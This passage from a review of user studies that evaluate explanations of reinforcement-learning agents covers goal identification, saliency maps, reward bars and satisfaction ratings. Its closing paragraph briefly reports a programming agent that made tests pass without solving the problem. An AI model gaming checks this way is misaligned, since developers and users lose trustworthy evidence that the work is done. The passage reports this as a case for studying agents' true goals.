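| Counterfactual policy | What would have to change for it to choose the ridge? | Counterfactual simulation | Mental model |
| Sub-goal | Where is it heading over the next few moves? | None | Mental model |
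| Goal | Does it put finding the hiker or avoiding damage first? | None | Mental model |
| Task completion | How many hikers do the drone and its operator find? | Application-grounded, if real operators take part | Task performance |
| Conflict within the team | How often do they search the same place? | Application-grounded, if real operators take part | Task performance |

In the goal test, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards. They then show people an explanation of one agent's decision and ask them to pick its goal from a list. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the reward. Classifiers don't need this test because people already know what a classifier was trained to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. But a drone that turns left might be looking for a hiker, saving its battery or avoiding a cliff, and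 the reward its designers chose may have produced behaviour they did not intend.

A test can't be used to evaluate explanations that give away its answer. An explanation that names the next action can't be evaluated by a test about the next action, and a counterfactual explanation usually contains the answer to the counterfactual question. No single test can therefore compare all kinds of explanation. A test about the agent's sub-goals would exclude the fewest, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label sub-goals by hand.

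None of these measures corresponds to DARPA's final stage, appropriate trust. Researchers can approximate a measure of it by asking people how confident they are in each answer and checking whether the confident answers are right.

### The argument about ratings

Many studies ask people only whether they found an explanation clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings measure opinions, not whether the explanation works. They add that the answers may depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. They also say that researchers often borrow questionnaires, particularly those of Hoffman and colleagues, without a grounding in survey design. They want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change what people do. That definition is too broad, because an explanation that persuades people to accept bad advice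 also changes what they do. Their actual measures are stricter, because most have right and wrong answers.

Ratings are still useful because people may refuse to work with an explanation they dislike, however accurate it makes them. DARPA's psychology team treated satisfaction as one stage among five, and Gyevnar and Towers also want researchers to keep collecting ratings and to compare them with performance. Researchers still disagree about whether ratings can substitute for measuring performance. If good ratings usually accompanied good performance, researchers could save money by using questionnaires instead. Several of the experiments below collected both measures.

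### Describing an agent and predicting it

Andrew Anderson, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University, part of DARPA's programme, tested two kinds of explanation in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. In two-hour sessions, participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, controlling a tank that had to attack one of four areas each turn.

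On each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw its choice. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing how much of each of six types of reward the agent expected from each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score.

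Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (*p* = .005). When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (*p* = .012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (*p* = .086). Part of the reward bars' advantage may come from the instructions, which described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, because this description is close to one of the ideas that earned marks.

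The bars also exposed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. During training the agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, so it still expected penalties for harming allies when it attacked enemies, even though the trained agent seemed never to attack an ally if it had another option. Developers would want to find this kind of fault, but only eight participants noticed it. All eight had seen the bars, and they made up about one in eight of the participants who had.

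The prediction results were less favourable. No group improved over the 14 turns. On four turns, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly, so they had little need of an explanation. On two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group did better than guessing. On three turns, the people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly assumed on one of these turns that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

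The group that described the agent best was therefore not reliably the best at predicting its behavior, although DARPA counted both abilities as signs of a good mental model. Researchers who claim that an explanation improves people's mental models need to say which ability they tested.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) found a clearer benefit for prediction. Their 120 participants watched agents play a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions. If someone asked why the agent had built supply depots and not barracks, the system answered that more depots would help the agent destroy more enemy units and buildings. The answer gave the action's immediate effect and the final goal but left out any steps between them.

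People who saw these causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better, and were more satisfied, than people who saw either of two alternatives. A satisfaction questionnaire would therefore have been enough to identify the best of the three methods in this study. The paper's abstract also lists trust as an improvement, but its introduction says that the effect on trust was not statistically significant. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports no significant effect. This is not necessarily a fault in the explanations, since people should trust an agent more only if it deserves it.

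Some of the same researchers later studied how people themselves explain agents. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, they collected 240 explanations that people wrote after watching StarCraft II agents. The researchers again asked participants to predict the agent's next action, but only to make them think about its behaviour.

### Saliency maps and reward bars beside a summary

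An early experiment, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), found that people could match saliency maps to the Pac-Man clips they came from. Matching them is a weak test of understanding, because someone could succeed by recognising where the objects were on the screen.

Later studies tried adding explanations of single decisions to summaries of an agent's play. Septon and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Huber, Weitz, André and Amir, three of whom also worked on the Septon study. The experiment combined saliency maps with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which select the moments when the choice of action matters most. The maps did little to improve participants' understanding and were hard to interpret correctly. This may be because participants saw them in videos.

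Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward bars on still images. In one experiment, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway, and in another, 159 judged agents playing Pac-Man. Participants saw either moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or moments sampled at random from the agent's play, and half of the conditions added reward bars. Participants then compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which the agent put first or whether it was indifferent.

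The bars improved accuracy in both experiments. HIGHLIGHTS improved it only in Pac-Man, and adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars brought no significant overall gain. It seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close, as with a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, or a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred hunting ghosts to eating ordinary pills:

| What people saw | Correct about the fast driver | Correct about the ghost hunter |
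|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments and reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars | 55% | 31% |

There were three possible answers, so someone who guessed would be right about a third of the time. Even the best groups did no better than that on the ghost hunter.

The experiment also suited reward bars unusually well. Participants had to say which reward mattered most to the agent, and the bars show how much of each reward it expects. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. In Pac-Man, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars display. The reward settings alone were not enough, because an agent that weighted all rewards equally still concentrated on ordinary pills, which are so numerous in the maze.

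These results show that reward bars can help people understand an agent's priorities, which is useful in debugging. The studies also differed in their use of videos and still images, so we can't conclude from them that reward bars are better than saliency maps in general.

Participants' satisfaction ratings did not reflect much of this difference in accuracy. In the motorway environment, the bars improved accuracy, but satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars answered less accurately than people who saw bars, but were about as satisfied.

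Participants in a user study also can't say which agent is better until they know what to judge it by, such as score or survival. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports a study in which participants compared Pac-Man agents. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the one that hunted them survived for only 708 steps but scored 2,036.

### Comparing an agent with a familiar one

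If an operator already knows how one drone behaves, an explanation of a new drone could describe only how its behaviour differs. Miller's account of contrastive explanation suggests that people would find such an explanation natural. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested the idea with an agent that moved through a maze of 20 by 20 squares.

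Participants first memorised the policy of a character called Alice, who moved up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stayed put if she was blocked. They then used decision trees to predict the agent's actions. A complete tree gave an action for every situation, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the agent differed from Alice and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as her. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten. The researchers tried every combination of sizes and measured how long people took and how difficult they found each question.

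Complete trees were generally better on at least one measure when they were no larger than the contrastive tree. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, the two did not differ significantly. The shorter explanation therefore did not measurably reduce participants' effort, even though all but one of them could recall Alice's policy when tested halfway through.

An earlier experiment by Lage and colleagues may help to explain this. People took longer when a rule used a newly defined term than when it repeated the full condition, and readers also have to work out what "same as Alice" means. An operator who had flown the older drone for years might not need the extra time. The trees also contrast only what two agents do, without giving reasons, whereas Miller's examples contrast the causes of two events. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions,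 so the results come from people who could already read such trees.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out the goal test that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
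| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

The last goal is irrational by human standards. The researchers included it because developers need to recognise when an agent has learned something they would never want.

They recruited 100 people online and showed everyone four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of the agent's play in a similar situation during training. The second used text and a chart to describe the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency map made with a method called SARFA. Participants answered four questions about each kind, choosing one of the four goals and rating their confidence. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

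The following table combines accuracy with the confidence ratings. An answer counts as confident if the participant chose either of the two highest ratings.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Confident answers that were correct | Average rating of understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
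| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers for each kind of explanation, guessing would seldom produce a score above 30 per cent, so the 34.9 per cent for expected rewards is better than chance overall. Towers and colleagues nevertheless credit only the video method, because it was the only one that beat chance on every goal.

The difference comes from the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign, and they did so 50.5 per cent of the time. On the other three goals, their accuracy averaged about 30 per cent, which is close to guessing. To tell those goals apart, they had to think about how often each agent would earn a reward. For example, the agent that aimed to survive earned a little on every step, while the one that hunted pills and ghosts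 could wait a long time and then earn several points.

Participants missed even the easy clue about half the time. A reader who used only the sign would identify every agent that wanted to lose a life and guess among three goals for the rest, and so would be right 50 per cent of the time overall. The explanation therefore probably contained much more information than participants got from it. Towers and colleagues point out that it was the most technical of the four, because participants needed some idea of what a reward is.

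Naming the next action led to 46.5 per cent accuracy for the agent that aimed to survive, but accuracy for the other agents combined was below chance. Participants chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100 cases. They may have preferred to believe that an agent was trying to stay alive, in which case some of their correct answers came from that preference. The video method has a similar weakness. For the agent that ate dots, 46 answers named energy pills and ghosts, and only 41 named the right goal.

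With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Random guessing is unlikely to produce this pattern, so people probably read the maps in similar ways and drew the wrong conclusions. A map can mark a ghost as important whether the agent plans to eat it, avoid it or be caught by it.

Participants were confident in more than half of the answers they based on the next action, but only 28 per cent of those confident answers were right. They said they understood this explanation about as well as the video, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the video. The explanation of expected rewards received the lowest ratings but led to the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy, and none between accuracy and ratings of how easy or understandable the explanations were. Accuracy generally rose with confidence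 for the video, but for the next action it tended to fall as confidence rose.

Participants' total time correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.325), and the best participant identified 9 of the 16 goals.

The study had no group without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers had suggested that a description of the next action could serve as the baseline instead. Compared with that description, saliency maps made people less accurate, while the video raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. But no group simply watched the agent play from the situation in question. The video was a recording of the agent, so its advantage may come from showing several seconds of behaviour. A developer who can already watch the agent might gain much less from it.

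The goal test also measures something that some of the methods were not designed to explain. Turning left may suit all four goals, so a statement of the next action can't distinguish between them, and a saliency map explains only one decision. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that an evaluation should match the claim, poor scores here do not show that these methods fail at their own purpose. They are evidence against using a saliency map to work out what an agent is trying to achieve. Towers had also helped to develop the video and expected-reward methods, which were designed to explain an agent's future and took the top two places.

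Several participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them, and the researchers would write clearer descriptions and ask more questions next time. Other experiments have given people more preparation. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used agents that ate food or hunted a ghost, participants first saw a worked example of each kind of explanation and the reasoning they might use. Better instructions might therefore raise the scores, especially for expected rewards, but they seem less likely to help explanations that fit several goals equally well.

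### Small studies and unsupported hopes

More recent studies have tried causal graphs, teaching exercises and readable policies, mostly with few participants. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) showed eight experienced players of strategy games causal graphs of how the numbers of different units affected one another. A graph might show that building more barracks leads to more long-range units, which reduce the enemy's heavy units. Participants then predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got all eight predictions right with the graphs and four of eight with SHAP values, even though in the SHAP condition they could also look back at earlier states.

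This is encouraging, but the difference is only four answers. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons. One expert was puzzled by two arrows showing that each unit type reduced the other until the experimenter helped clarify that they represented a trade-off in production, help that an operator working alone would not have. Participants' average trust ratings were above 4 out of 5, but the study did not test whether they would notice an incorrect graph.

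*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrowed a method from mathematics teaching in which pupils correct somebody else's mistake. The 39 participants watched simulated robots move around a grid and had to learn what the robots valued. One robot had to deliver a package, and its route depended on whether crossing mud was worse than going around it. The researchers disguised the mud as coloured squares so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about mud.

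After each set of demonstrations, the control group predicted the robot's route. A second group also explained its reasoning, and a third group corrected a wrong route before making its prediction. The wrong route was chosen because many people in an earlier study had made that mistake. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robots' behavior on tests taken immediately and about a day later.

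Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting help people remember a policy, because the control group's average score fell between the two tests while the other groups' scores rose. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .59 for correct routes). Only 30 people returned for the second test, and the group that explained its reasoning shrank from 13 to eight, so those who stayed may have been the more committed learners. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people in each group.

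Most participants who had to explain their reasoning in writing considered costs and rewards, for example by asking whether a detour was worth it. They generally predicted the robots' behaviour better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. This suggests that explanations of rewards fit the way many people naturally think about agents. It doesn't show that teaching others to reason this way would help, because better learners may have been more likely to choose it.

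Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to use a decision tree to predict what a Ms. Pacman agent would do in four situations, and then to rate their trust in the tree. The study had no comparison group, and the task was mostly arithmetic because participants compared numbered features with thresholds.

The study closest to an ordinary workplace did not involve reinforcement learning. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built an agent that schedules nurses according to written rules and asked 12 people to rate two of its explanations. Nine said that each explanation made sense on first reading.

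According to one of these explanations, "all possible schedules would violate policies" if a nurse called Howard worked a certain day shift. But the program had not ruled out every schedule. In this case, it stopped searching after failing to find a better schedule within five seconds. Ten of the 12 participants still rated their understanding of this explanation 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of clarity can't reveal such an error, because readers can't see what the program did.

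### From games to operators

None of these experiments with trained agents is application-grounded. The participants were students, people recruited online and players of strategy games, and none of them had to supervise an agent as part of their job or answer for its mistakes. The eight players in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who knew strategy games well, came closest to being experts.

Researchers could test explanations with operators by showing rescue coordinators recordings of a drone's earlier searches and giving explanations to only half of the coordinators. Each coordinator would then decide which new searches to entrust to the drone. If the drone would fail in some of those searches, researchers could measure appropriate trust directly. They could also count the hikers found to learn whether the explanations were worth the time spent reading them.

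Until someone runs such tests, the ranking of methods in these games is a poor guide to what operators need. In the Oregon State experiment, the same explanations helped the same participants on some turns of a game and hindered them on others. A search drone has more possible actions than a tank with four targets, and its operator may have months to learn how it behaves. That practice could make reward bars easier to use, or make them unnecessary.

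The weakness of ratings is more likely to generalize. In studies of both agents and classifiers, across several tasks, people felt they understood explanations that did not help them. The mismatch is not universal, since Madumal and colleagues found that satisfaction and performance rose together. Still, an operator's satisfaction is not enough to show that an explanation is safe to rely on.

Games also make it easier to identify an agent's goal than it would be in practice. Towers and colleagues gave participants a list of four goals that included the right one. Developers investigating a deployed agent have no such list, and the true goal may be one that nobody has considered. For example, the programming agent that OpenAI studied sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem, and a list containing only "write correct code" and "write short code" would have left out the goal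 of passing the tests.
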